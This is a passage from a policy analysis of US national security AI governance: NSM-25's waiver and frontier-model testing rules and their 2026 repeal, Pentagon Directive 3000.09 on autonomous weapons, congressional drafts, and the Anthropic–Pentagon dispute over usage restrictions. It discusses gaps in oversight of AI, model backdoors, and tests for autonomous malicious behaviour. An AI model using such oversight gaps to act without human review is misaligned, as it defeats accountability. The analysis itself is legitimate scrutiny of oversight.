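An agency's chief AI officer could waive any of the minimum practices for a particular AI application for up to a year, and could renew the waiver. The officer could not delegate the decision and had to justify it in a written finding. These requirements, and two of the three permitted grounds for a waiver, were essentially the same as under the civilian rules. The framework added the third ground, "exceptionally grave damage to national security", but this probably made little difference because the existing ground of an impediment to critical operations was already broad.

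The officer first had to consult the agency's privacy and civil-liberties officers "or other relevant agency officials". Because of the "or", consulting only operations staff might have been enough.

The framework required much faster reporting of waivers to senior officials than the civilian rules, under which agencies tell OMB within 30 days. The chief AI officer had to tell agency leadership immediately, and the head of the department and the president's national security adviser within three days. But a waiver could take effect without approval from any of the officials notified.

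Civilian agencies must generally publish a summary and justification of each waiver, but the Pentagon, the Director of National Intelligence and other departments had to publish only the yearly total and the number still active. Those figures would not have shown whether the waivers concerned supply forecasts or strike planning. Privacy and civil-liberties officers did have to include every waiver, with its justification, in their annual reports under a 2007 law that followed the 9/11 Commission's recommendations. Under that law, the reports would have gone to congressional committees and to the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent federal body.

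The third pillar also required agencies to compile a yearly inventory of high-impact uses, including those under waiver, describing each use, its benefits, its risks and how the agency managed those risks. The inventory went to the national security adviser, not the public. Agencies had 270 days to update their data policies, including how to handle models trained on information later found to be inaccurate or improperly obtained.

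Each agency needed a chief AI officer and an AI governance board of senior officials within 60 days. As in civilian agencies, the chief AI officer both promoted the use of AI and granted the waivers. The officer or an appointee also chaired the board, which received the independent evaluations, and the framework explicitly allowed the officer to conduct them. A single official could therefore have evaluated a system, received the evaluation on the board's behalf and waived the practices the system failed to meet.

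Other officials, who reported directly to the head of the agency or the principal deputy, had to oversee privacy, civil liberties and safety. They had to produce a report at least once a year and make it unclassified and public as far as secrecy allowed. Under the fourth pillar, agencies had to train developers, users and the officials who approve systems, and identify who assesses each kind of risk. Agencies also had to set up procedures for reporting and investigating misuse, and update whistleblower protections so that staff could raise concerns about AI. The framework set no deadline for any of this, and a footnote ruled out lawsuits to enforce the document.

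### Government testing of frontier models

NSM-25 also organized government testing of AI models. It made the AI Safety Institute, a unit of NIST, the main point of contact between the government and private AI developers. In the White House's *Background Press Call* (2024), a senior official called the memorandum the institute's "formal charter". According to Covington, the institute had already signed agreements with two companies in August 2024 that gave it access to major new models before and after release.

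The institute was to test at least two frontier models before their public release, within 180 days and if companies cooperated. The tests would measure whether a model could help with cyberattacks, speed up the development of chemical or biological weapons, carry out malicious behavior on its own, or automate the building of other models that could do these things. The institute was also to send the results to the developer and the national security adviser, publish guidance on testing, and report to the president every year.

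Other agencies handled tests that required classified knowledge. The NSA had 120 days to develop rapid classified tests of whether models could accelerate offensive cyber operations. The Department of Energy was to do the same for nuclear and radiological risks. In its initial evaluations, it had to examine a model within 30 days of receiving it, both as supplied and, where appropriate, after modifications that might make it more dangerous. It also had to work with the institute and the Department of Homeland Security to plan classified tests for chemical and biological threats. Any agency that tested a model for safety had to share the results with the institute within 30 days, subject to rules on classified information.

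These tests were voluntary for companies and measured what a model might help an attacker do. They would not have shown whether a model could summarize intercepted messages accurately. NSM-25 expressly left that question to the agency that wanted to use the model, and the institute's responsibilities did not extend to evaluating AI "for the potential use by the United States Government for national security purposes".

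A reporter on the White House call raised the problem of commercial models that hallucinate (produce false information) or have high false-positive rates. An official replied that agencies must accredit national security systems as fit for a particular mission, and that pilots and experiments would expose difficulties. However, the framework required agencies to test for such errors only in high-impact uses. It encouraged but did not require testing of, for example, an assistant that summarized reports for an analyst who then wrote an independent assessment.

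### Criticism from two directions

Civil-liberties groups objected most strongly to self-policing. Toomey argued in the Just Security collection that national security agencies would decide behind closed doors how to reduce risks to people's lives and rights. The Center for Democracy & Technology also thought the policy relied too much on agencies to police themselves, according to Miller (2024), in *Biden administration's government guardrails for AI face criticism from advocacy groups*. Patel said the Department of Homeland Security's civil-rights and privacy offices had failed to stop racial and religious profiling and intelligence reports on journalists because they had weak powers and lacked support from leadership. This example is the most concrete evidence in the debate against the assumption that an internal privacy officer would block a program that the agency's leadership wanted.

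Ashley Deeks, a law professor and former deputy legal adviser to the National Security Council, observed that NSM-25 did not require any reports to Congress. The framework's clause on waiver reports partly addresses this, because the 2007 law sends those reports to Congress. But Patel noted that such reports had often been "sanitized" and short on detail. Deeks also suggested that high-impact operations should go through an interagency review led by the National Security Council, and that this review should be hard to avoid. The framework instead left approval of risky uses to each agency's leadership.

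Patel said secrecy kept outsiders from knowing which programs came under OMB's rules and which under the framework, so they could not assess whether the safeguards were adequate. The Biden administration's documents partly addressed this by requiring departments to publish their guidance and oversight reports as far as they could. However, each agency would still have decided how much it could publish, even if it had something to hide.

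Critics made much the same complaint about civilian waivers. The Policing Project's *White House AI Policy* (2024) argued that law enforcement agencies covered by OMB's rules had too much discretion to "unilaterally grant themselves a waiver". The Brennan Center noted that nobody outside the agencies reviewed those decisions either. The main difference was that the public could not read the justifications for national security waivers.

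Others worried that the framework would hold agencies back. In *Implications of Biden's national security memorandum for artificial intelligence*, R Street, a free-market think tank, urged officials to keep reviewing the lists so that they did not unduly limit national security uses, since adversaries would not observe similar limits. R Street was also wary of giving the Commerce Department, NIST's parent, a larger national security role. This second concern was weaker than it seemed, because the AI Safety Institute had no say in whether the Pentagon or an intelligence agency could use a model.

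Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, answered the first concern in a speech at the National Defense University, *Remarks by APNSA Jake Sullivan on AI and National Security* (2024). He said that "uncertainty breeds caution", so officials who doubt that a system is safe are slower to adopt it. He compared the framework to early railroad safety standards, which allowed trains to run faster. An official on the White House call made a similar argument about legal clarity, saying that agencies experiment less when they do not know what they may do. This is plausible for an officer who avoids a useful tool for fear of breaking the law, but less convincing for one who already knows that the tool is lawful and now has to complete an impact assessment, an evaluation and a training program before using it.

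The Trump administration took up the complaint when it repealed NSM-25. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026) said the memorandum had burdened adoption with "ideological mandates" and fostered dependence on single vendors. It did not identify the mandates, but it most likely meant the provisions on bias and one that directed chief AI officers to promote equity and inclusion in AI governance. The text of NSM-25 gives little support to the charge about vendors, since it sought recommendations for purchasing rules that would give the government access to a wide range of AI systems and keep the market competitive.

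The White House gave no example of a system that the framework had delayed, nor had the Biden officials given an example of one it had sped up. Adoption continued while NSM-25 was formally in force. In May 2026, a month before the repeal, the Pentagon announced agreements with eight AI companies to deploy their products on its classified networks, according to the same White House fact sheet. The framework was therefore unlikely to have been a serious obstacle by then, though the agreements might have come sooner without it, or agencies might not have been applying it.

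### From the change of president to the repeal

Biden left office 88 days after signing NSM-25, before most of its deadlines, which left the later tasks to the next administration. Agencies were supposed to appoint chief AI officers and set up governance boards by late December 2024. The deadline for the NSA's cyber tests was in February 2025, and April 22 was the deadline for the minimum practices, each department's own guidance and the AI Safety Institute's first tests. The departments' first progress reports to the president were due in July.

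NSM-25 was a separate presidential directive, so Trump's revocation of Executive Order 14110 in January 2025 did not in itself cancel it. A further order that month, which the Benton Institute's *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* reproduces in part, directed White House advisers to review every action taken under the revoked order. NSM-25 was one of those actions, since its first section says it fulfills Executive Order 14110.

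Its formal status did not change until June 5, 2026, when the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) stated that it "rescinds and replaces National Security Memorandum-25 and associated guidance". The wording implies that NSM-25 had remained in force until then. Agency officials in 2025 still had good reason to doubt that anyone would enforce it. The president had revoked the order behind it, the White House was reviewing it, and in April, the month the minimum practices were due to begin, OMB dropped it from the list of policies for exempt systems. OMB also replaced M-24-10, whose lists of uses the framework had borrowed.

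It is much harder to establish what agencies did during those 19 months. The inventories and waiver justifications went to government officials, and the progress reports went to the president. Only the departments' guidance, their added categories of AI and the yearly waiver totals were meant for the public, and even complete sets would not have shown whether a particular system had passed a realistic test. Neither the repeal memorandum nor its fact sheet gives any figures on waivers, inventories or completed assessments.

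Some signs of compliance are weak evidence. M-24-10 already required most agencies to have a chief AI officer, so having one does not show that an agency followed the framework. R Street pointed out in 2024 that the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office had done extensive work on AI policy before NSM-25, so a Pentagon program that tested its AI carefully in 2025 may have done so under the department's own policies.

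Observers disagreed about how much the repeal changed. The privacy group EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) described it as a removal of guardrails. Two former Pentagon officials were less alarmed in Breaking Defense's *Trump memo on AI aims to avoid repeat of Anthropic debacle*. Jack Shanahan, who founded the Pentagon's Joint AI Center, did not see a dramatic break and approved of the new memorandum's emphasis on testing and control. Michael Horowitz, who helped write the Biden-era policies, found "a lot more continuity here than change".

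The new White House memorandum still calls for testing and accountability, as Shanahan and Horowitz note, but it omits the framework's list of prohibited uses, its presumptions about high-impact AI and its three-day deadline for reporting waivers. The rescission took effect immediately, while the replacement policy for AI in national security systems was not due for another 90 days.

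## The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons

Directive 3000.09 is the Pentagon's main safety rule for AI in combat. It covers weapons that can choose or pursue targets with some independence. The first version dates from November 2012. Deputy Secretary of Defense Kathleen Hicks approved the current version, *DoD Directive 3000.09 Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), in January of that year. OMB's rules do not apply to AI inside these weapons because the weapons are national security systems, and the 2024 framework left these weapons to the directive.

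The directive bans no type of weapon, but it sets out what a program must test and whose approval it needs. According to Breaking Defense's *DoD’s clarified AI policy flashes ‘green light’ for robotic weapons* (2023), the revision grew from 15 pages to 24, adding ethical principles and a flowchart for approvals, but still did not forbid anyone to build or deploy lethal autonomous weapons. The directive applies to every part of the Pentagon, including the NSA and the Defense Intelligence Agency, but not to the CIA.

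### What counts as autonomous

Under the directive, a weapon system is autonomous if it can "select and engage targets" on its own after someone has activated it. The definition includes "operator-supervised" weapons, which someone watches and can stop.

A semi-autonomous weapon is intended to engage only individual targets, or "specific target groups", that an operator has selected. The weapon may find and track possible targets, rank them, time the shot and steer itself to the target, as long as a person decides what to attack. The operator can select a particular formation of enemy tanks as a specific target group, but not a particular model of tank.

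These definitions do not depend on whether the weapon contains AI. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* says that Israel's Harpy drone, which could find and destroy radar emitters by itself in the early 1990s, is arguably autonomous under the Pentagon's wording. The article argues for tighter definitions. In one of its examples, a brigade sends a drone swarm against a tank formation spotted 20 minutes earlier, but the tanks scatter for cover before the swarm arrives. If the drones then hunt the tanks one by one, it is unclear whether they are still attacking the group the commander selected or choosing their own targets.

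A second problem with the wording is that some weapons fit both definitions, because the directive defines autonomous weapons by what they can do and semi-autonomous weapons by how their users intend to use them. Just Security gives the example of the Altius drones made by Anduril, a defense company. They can recognize and track targets and coordinate as a swarm, but Anduril's chief executive said in a 2023 interview that an operator must approve each attack. Under the directive, a weapon intended only for semi-autonomous use does not need senior approval, even if a change of settings or orders would make it autonomous. Commanders would still need approval to use it that way, but they would be restrained by orders rather than by the weapon's design.

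### Human judgment

Commanders and operators of either kind of weapon must be able to apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" when it uses force, a phrase the directive does not define. *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026) cites Kelley Sayler of the Congressional Research Service for the view that the standard requires broader human involvement in decisions about how, when, where and why to use the weapon, rather than manual control. On that reading, an officer could study an area, conclude that only enemy radars operate there and send a drone to destroy any it finds, without anyone seeing the individual target before the strike.

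The directive does not require a human in the loop, though the Pentagon has described its policy that way. A defense official told NOTUS in June 2026 that the department ensures "a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions", and cited the directive (*The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*). People usually take "in the loop" to mean that a person approves each attack, and the directive has a process for approving weapons that operate without that step.

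American diplomats told the United Nations in 2016 that the standard was deliberately flexible because the right amount of judgment depends on the setting. That flexibility is reasonable for a missile-defense gun that has seconds to react, but it leaves outside critics with almost nothing to measure a weapon against. One critic, Tsotniashvili, told Small Wars Journal (2026) that "ambiguity serves the interest of those deploying these systems."

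### Testing

The testing rules cover both autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, regardless of how the Pentagon buys them. Each weapon must go through verification and validation to check that its hardware and software meet the specification and suit the purpose. It must then undergo developmental testing, which engineers use to find faults, and operational testing under realistic conditions. The tests must account for an enemy who adapts and uses countermeasures, and must check for unanticipated behavior.

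For weapons with AI, testers must also confirm that the AI meets its design requirements for robustness and that the program can quickly reprogram the weapon's autonomy algorithms on new data. The program must test changes made after the first round of operational testing to make sure they have not degraded critical safety features. When a software update gives the weapon a new operating state, the director of operational test and evaluation, who heads the Pentagon's independent testing office, can order tests of how the weapon behaves in that state.

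These rules are considerably more demanding than OMB's M-25-21, but neither sets a passing standard. The directive calls for "sufficient confidence" that a weapon will work as intended, and defines minimizing failures as reducing unintended attacks to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives". The under secretary for research and engineering is supposed to oversee work on minimum thresholds of risk and reliability, but the directive contains no figures.

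Weapons must also use technologies that the relevant personnel can audit and explain, where appropriate. A program that let a frontier model select targets would have difficulty meeting this requirement, since nobody can yet fully explain why such a model gives a particular answer.

### Two senior reviews

Most autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. For major programs, formal development begins at Milestone B, the decision to start full engineering work. Fielding means making the weapon available for operational use, which does not include tests, exercises or experiments.

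| | Before formal development | Before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Who must approve | Under secretary for policy; under secretary for research and engineering; vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | Under secretary for policy; under secretary for acquisition and sustainment; vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff |
| Human judgment | The design allows for it | The program has demonstrated it, including through training and doctrine |
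| Testing | Plans exist for realistic tests | Tests have assessed performance and shown that operators can have unintended behavior corrected quickly |
| Failures | The design minimizes them and accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets | Protections are in place, with monitoring for changes that could cause failures |
| AI ethics | Plans exist to follow the Pentagon's principles and strategy | Deployment and use will follow them |
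| Law | Preliminary legal review complete | Full legal review complete |

The first review also checks that the weapon will finish an attack within the time and area its commander intended, and that if it can't, it will stop or request more input from an operator. A working group with members from the testing office, the general counsel's office and the chief digital and AI office supports the reviewers. All of these people work for the Pentagon, and the head of the testing office has no vote.

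An approved weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, missions, targets, operating environment or expected enemy countermeasures change so much that it falls outside the original approval. Suppliers of frontier models release new versions several times a year, so the Pentagon could repeatedly have to decide whether a weapon that relied on one needs a new review. The directive does not specify how large a change in a model's behavior would require one.

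It is also hard to tell how often anyone has used the process. Human Rights Watch's *Review of the 2023 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2023) quotes a 2019 report in which the Congressional Research Service said it knew of no weapon that had gone through senior review. At a briefing in January 2023, a defense official declined to comment on individual systems. If few weapons have gone through review, the military may have built few that require it, or program managers may be designing and labeling their weapons to avoid it.

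### Exempt weapons and waivers

Four classes of weapon do not need senior review:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no mode in which they are intended to be autonomous
- operator-supervised weapons that defend bases or crewed vehicles, ships and aircraft against sudden or mass attacks, and select only materiel targets (objects such as missiles and drones, not people)
- operator-supervised weapons that defend remotely piloted or autonomous vehicles and vessels, again against materiel targets only
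- autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, against materiel targets

Suppose the Army installs an automatic gun at a base. If the gun fires only at incoming drones, while a soldier supervises and can stop it, it is exempt from both reviews. If the Army also allows it to select as targets people who climb the fence, it needs both. The exempt version must still meet the rules on testing and human judgment and get approval through the ordinary purchasing process.

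The service developing the weapon initially decides whether the weapon is exempt. It can ask the working group for advice but does not have to. Pentagon purchasing guidance is supposed to require a written record of the decision. Human Rights Watch considered the directive an inadequate response to the risks of autonomous weapons and complained, among other things, that outsiders could not tell who decides whether a weapon needs review.

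The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior reviews "in cases of urgent military need". Only the four officials who conduct the reviews may request a waiver. The directive does not define an urgent need, require written reasons or set an expiry date for waivers. OMB's civilian waivers, by comparison, need a written justification and yearly recertification.

The waiver clause applies only to the reviews. The weapon must still go through realistic testing and allow for human judgment, and its military service must still complete a legal review. But after a waiver, the three senior officials no longer have to confirm that these requirements have been met before troops use the weapon.

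### Software that advises people

The directive does not apply to autonomous or semi-autonomous systems "that are not weapon systems". It also excludes unarmed vehicles, mines, unguided munitions, munitions that an operator steers by hand, and cyber capabilities. In DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023), Michael Horowitz, who then ran the Pentagon office responsible for the policy, said the directive excluded cyber capabilities because other policies governed them and the department saw no need to add them to this one.

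For frontier models, the directive's most important exclusion is the one for systems that are not weapons. A language model that reads intelligence reports and drafts a list of targets does not fire anything, and a person decides how to use the list. US forces reportedly used Anthropic's model Claude to help identify targets in the 2026 war in Iran. If the same model ranked targets inside a drone's control system, the drone would be a semi-autonomous weapon, and the military service responsible for it would have to test it against realistic enemy deception. The directive requires no test if the model ranks the same targets on a headquarters planning network.

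The hypothetical targeting cell is therefore worse off than in 2024, when the framework at least required rigorous testing before the cell could use AI to estimate casualties. The law of war and the rules of engagement still bind its officers, but these rules govern the decision to attack. An officer can follow them carefully and still rely on an untested model.

The boundary will probably become harder to apply. Scale AI, a defense contractor, promotes "agentic warfare", in which AI systems plan and carry out multi-step tasks and propose courses of action to commanders. According to Just Security, it is unclear where such systems would fall in the directive's categories. If a planning agent chose a target and passed it to a separate missile after a person quickly clicked to approve it, the missile would be semi-autonomous and the agent might not count as a weapon, even though the agent had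 made the choice that the directive is meant to control.

### Ethical principles and testing manuals

The Pentagon's five AI ethical principles, which the secretary of defense adopted in February 2020, cover advisory software as well as weapons:

- *Responsible*: personnel exercise appropriate judgment and care, and remain responsible for the AI.
- *Equitable*: the department takes deliberate steps to minimize unintended bias.
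- *Traceable*: relevant personnel understand the technology, and can audit its methods and data sources.
- *Reliable*: each AI capability has explicit, well-defined uses, and the department tests its safety, security and effectiveness within those uses throughout its life.
- *Governable*: the department can detect unintended behavior and switch the system off.

The fourth principle comes closest to a general duty to test. It is hard to apply to a frontier model, because a model that thousands of staff can ask anything has no well-defined set of uses. It also does not specify who must test a system, by when, or what happens if the system fails. The department's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Strategy and Implementation Pathway* of June 2022 was meant to turn the principles into practical steps.

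The directive makes both documents compulsory for weapons, and the senior reviewers must verify that a program follows them. For other software, the principles have only the force of a secretary's memorandum, which the department can enforce through its chain of command but which has no approval process behind it. M-25-21 still referred agencies to the strategy in April 2025, and the 2023 directive still incorporates both documents. The Pentagon's 2023 press release, *DoD Announces Update to DoD Directive 3000.09, 'Autonomy In Weapon Systems'*, is now labeled as part of a "historical collection", but that label applies to the web page and does not cancel the policy.

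Department leaders may nonetheless give the documents less weight than they used to. In a January 2026 memorandum on AI strategy, which Basumallik and colleagues quote, Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". A program manager choosing between meeting a delivery date and testing for another month would know that the secretary preferred meeting the date.

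The detailed testing procedures are in separate documents. The directive requires weapons programs to follow Instruction 5000.89 when they test resistance to cyberattack, and Military Standard 882E on system safety. The chief digital and AI office also issues guidance on testing AI in weapons, but the directive does not require programs to follow it. The testing office's Manual 5000.101 of December 2024 covers operational testing of AI-enabled systems in general, so it could apply to a targeting program that the directive does not cover, if the testing office oversees that program.

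The Pentagon's budget request for fiscal 2027 would cut that office's funding by two-thirds, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The office may soon have much less capacity for oversight as a result.

### What the Pentagon must report to Congress

The directive does not require reports to anyone outside the executive branch. Since 2023, Congress has added three reporting requirements, each through the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the yearly law that sets defense policy. All three reports go to the congressional defense committees.

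The National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal 2024 requires a briefing within 30 days of any change to the directive that describes the change and the reasons for it. The act for 2025 requires annual reports, through December 31, 2029, on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons under the directive. Section 1061 of the act for 2026 requires written notice within 30 days of any waiver. According to Basumallik and colleagues, the notice must be unclassified, though it may have a classified annex, and must give the rationale, describe the weapon and state how long the waiver will probably last.

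Section 1061 partly repairs the waiver clause, because the deputy secretary must now be able to give a written reason for a waiver and say roughly when it will end. Congress learns of the waiver only after it is granted, and the section gives Congress no power to block it. More importantly, a military service needs no waiver, and Congress gets no notice, if the service classifies its weapon as semi-autonomous or as one of the exempt defensive kinds. If the committees received no waiver notices for a year, they could not tell whether the military had followed the directive strictly or had avoided it by the way it classified its weapons.

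### The update due in September 2026

President Trump's national security memorandum of June 5, 2026 ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, by September 3. By early December, the Pentagon had published no new version, and there was no public sign that anything had replaced the 2023 directive. The Pentagon may have missed the deadline, or it may have finished an update without releasing it. If it did finish one, the 2024 act would have entitled the defense committees to a briefing within 30 days, but neither they nor the Pentagon must disclose that a briefing took place.

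Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, objected to the deadline a week after Trump set it. In a letter to Hegseth, Gallego (2026) argued that a rushed revision could weaken testing and lead to attacks on friendly troops or civilians. If such an accident happened in an allied country, the United States might lose its bases or overflight rights there, so an adversary would have a reason to cause one by manipulating a poorly tested weapon.

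The letter asked six questions:

1. How will the new directive prevent attacks on US troops by autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, or as a result of AI targeting recommendations?
2. Has the Pentagon assessed whether adversaries want to exploit incidents to undermine US access to allied territory?
3. How is it balancing rapid adoption against the risk of manipulation by adversaries?
4. What safeguards protect civilians in host countries?
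5. Has the Pentagon briefed allies on autonomous weapons in or crossing their territory, and how regularly?
6. Which staff are responsible for reducing civilian harm from these systems, and does the Pentagon's autonomous warfare group have any of its own?

The first and last questions cover advisory software, which the current directive omits. Gallego asked for answers by June 26 but had received none when NOTUS reported on the letter later that month.

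Horowitz, who had worked on the 2023 revision, was less worried. He told NOTUS that the existing text was written to adapt to new technology and that he trusted the military to insist on reliable weapons. Commanders have strong reasons to avoid a weapon that might hit their own troops, but those reasons are weaker when the people at risk are foreign civilians, or when nobody notices a plausible but wrong entry in a target list. Horowitz also thought Congress could make a difference by writing into law the human role in decisions to use force.

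### The House and Senate drafts

Both chambers included provisions on autonomous weapons in their drafts of the fiscal 2027 NDAA. The House Armed Services Committee approved its bill on June 4, 2026, and the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a different one on June 10. The Senate text, which the committee's Republican majority accepted, largely follows a bill by Democrats Chris Coons and Jack Reed. The House Armed Services Committee's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* summarizes the House provisions as they stood in May. JED's *House Armed Services Committee Approves FY 2027 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) shows that the main one, section 1513, remained in the committee's final bill.

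| | Senate committee | House committee |
|---|---|---|
| Method | Writes requirements into law | Orders the Pentagon to rewrite its policies, including Directive 3000.09 |
| Senior reviews | Makes the 2023 reviews law | Leaves the approval rules to the Pentagon |
| Human role | "Ultimate human responsibility", with supervision, a way to stop the weapon and records of how it selected targets | The Pentagon sets "risk-informed" requirements for human involvement |
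| AI that advises | No planning of attacks without appropriate human judgment | New policy must cover AI that supports, recommends or materially influences decisions on force |
| Failures | A repository of failures, unintended behavior and near misses | A program to report, analyze and fix AI incidents and vulnerabilities |

The Senate draft would write the reviews into law, so a deputy secretary could not drop them by issuing a new directive. It would also forbid using AI for any decision to launch a nuclear weapon. According to Bloomberg Tax's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026), it would ban using the technology to monitor, track, profile or target individuals in the United States. But the draft keeps the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment". It lists features a weapon must have, such as a means of intervening, and does not specify what the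 person using it must know or decide.

The House draft is better suited to frontier models because section 1513 explicitly covers software that recommends an attack, and the new policy would have to include testing and auditing for that software. Its weakness is that the Pentagon would write the requirements and could make them lenient.

Senator Adam Schiff's separate bill, the U.S. Senate's *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026* (2026), uses broader definitions than either. It would count a weapon as autonomous if it can identify, select *or* engage targets alone, while the directive requires that it both select and engage them. The bill would bar a drone that lost contact with its operator from attacking targets that no person had selected. It would also fix the ethical principles and the 2022 strategy as they stood on January 1, 2025, and require 30 days' public notice before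 any revision took effect. Its requirements cover AI that recommends targets, but only in "an autonomous weapon system or semi-autonomous weapon system", so a stand-alone language model could still fall outside them.

The House passed its NDAA in July by 216 votes to 212 (Williams, *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill*, 2026). The Senate's version was stalled at the time (Breaking Defense, *House passes 2027 NDAA while measure remains stalled in the Senate*, 2026). In late October, the Center for American Progress was still urging Congress to include limits on military AI in the final act (*Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*). There was no sign of a final act by early December.

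The Pentagon is meanwhile preparing to use many more of these weapons. In September, Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command, which needs authority from Congress. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes a November 30 memo that sets a target of having the command operating by October 1, 2027. If Congress passes no legislation, Hegseth would instead delegate powers he already has, according to the memo.

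## The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon over permitted uses

When no public rule requires the Pentagon to test a language model before relying on it, the supplier's usage policy may be the only outside limit on how the department uses it. In early 2026, the Pentagon clashed with Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, over the company's refusal to let the military use Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon insisted that Anthropic permit every lawful use, and excluded the company from its supply chain when it refused. One federal court has since held the sanctions unlawful, while another has upheld part of them under a different law.

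### The January 2026 strategy memorandum

Defense Secretary Hegseth set out the department's position in a January 9 memorandum, *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War* (Department of War, 2026). He told officials to use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". He gave the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment 180 days, until July 8, to add "any lawful use" language to every department contract for AI services.

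In the memorandum, Hegseth also wrote that moving too slowly is riskier than "imperfect alignment". Alignment is the degree to which a model does what its developers and users intend, so he was asking program managers to accept some misbehavior in exchange for speed. He wanted the latest commercial models in use within 30 days of their public release, and made this a primary criterion for buying them. He told officials to eliminate "blockers" in processes including testing and certification, and ordered a monthly Barrier Removal Board that could waive requirements not set by statute.

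That authority could extend to most of the Pentagon's own safeguards for AI, because the ethical principles, the testing manuals and Directive 3000.09 are all department policy. It is unclear from the memorandum whether the new board could waive the directive's senior reviews. If a contract allows "any lawful use", the only limits on that use are therefore the law and whichever of these policies the department chooses to keep.

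### What Anthropic refused

Defense and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). From March 2025, the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a version for national security customers, through the platforms of Anthropic's partners. The usage policy for this work had fewer restrictions than the commercial one. By January 2026 it allowed foreign intelligence analysis, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection, but it had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

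At first the Pentagon did not treat these prohibitions as a security problem. While they were in place, it gave Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

The disagreement began in fall 2025, when the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a platform meant to give the Pentagon's three million personnel access to commercial models. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept the two prohibitions. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, Emil Michael, exchanged emails and draft contract language from December until early March.

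The two prohibitions were narrow. As worded, neither covered a weapon that attacks only targets a person has selected, or software that recommends targets to a person. So the hypothetical targeting cell could apparently have used Claude to propose targets without breaching Anthropic's terms.

Hegseth met Amodei on February 24. According to the court, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said that other vendors had never raised them. He gave the company until 5:00 p.m. on February 27 to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, the Pentagon would designate it a supply chain risk, or might invoke the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law on industrial mobilization, to force Anthropic to provide Claude without the restrictions. These threats are hard to reconcile, since they treat the same company as both a risk the military must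 avoid and an essential supplier. Amodei refused publicly on February 26.

### The sanctions

President Trump responded on February 27 with a social media post ordering every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, though he gave the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out. Just over an hour later, Hegseth announced that the Pentagon would designate the company a supply chain risk. He also barred every contractor, supplier and partner of the military from "any commercial activity" with Anthropic, including activity unrelated to defense. Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth* (2026) that he had no legal authority for this wider ban, and the government's lawyers later conceded the point.

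Civilian agencies complied within days. The Treasury, the State Department and the Department of Veterans Affairs cut off access or began to do so, although Michael's stated concern was military operations. Hegseth signed the formal designation on March 3. Two days later, the Pentagon's chief information officer told the department to remove Anthropic's products from all its systems within 180 days. Anthropic estimated that the full set of sanctions could reduce its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars.

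Michael set out the reasons in a four-page memo:

- Anthropic could disable or alter Claude in the middle of a military operation.
- The model was a "black box" that might contain hidden biases or backdoors.
- Anthropic had asked for an approval role in operational decisions.
- The company had become hostile in the press during private negotiations.
- One of its executives had questioned the use of Claude in an active operation.

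The last point concerned a conversation with a contractor. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) cites media reports that the contractor was the software company Palantir and that the operation was the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on January 3. Anthropic suggested the episode was a misunderstanding, and Amodei had told the Pentagon before the sanctions that the company did not object to the use.

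On March 4, the day after the formal designation, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract and wrote that they were "very close". The email is hard to explain if he believed that Anthropic might sabotage its own software.

### Two laws and two rulings

The Pentagon relied on two laws, and Anthropic challenged it in two courts on March 9. Congress gave the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, exclusive power to review designations under the second law.

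| | Section 3252 of Title 10 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Risk covered | An "adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert a system | Any person may manipulate a product so as to deny its function; no bad motive needed, in the majority's view |
| Systems at issue | National security systems | The Pentagon's information systems, including contractors' use of Claude in them |
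| Court | Northern District of California | D.C. Circuit |
| Interim ruling | Blocked the sanctions on March 26 | Refused to block the designation on April 8 |
| Main ruling | Unlawful, August 27 | Lawful by 2 votes to 1, September 25 |
| Latest position | Set aside | In force; Anthropic has asked for a rehearing |

Section 3252 uses the same definition of a national security system as the exemption from OMB's AI rules. The secretary of defense therefore has a special power to exclude suppliers from systems where OMB requires no testing.

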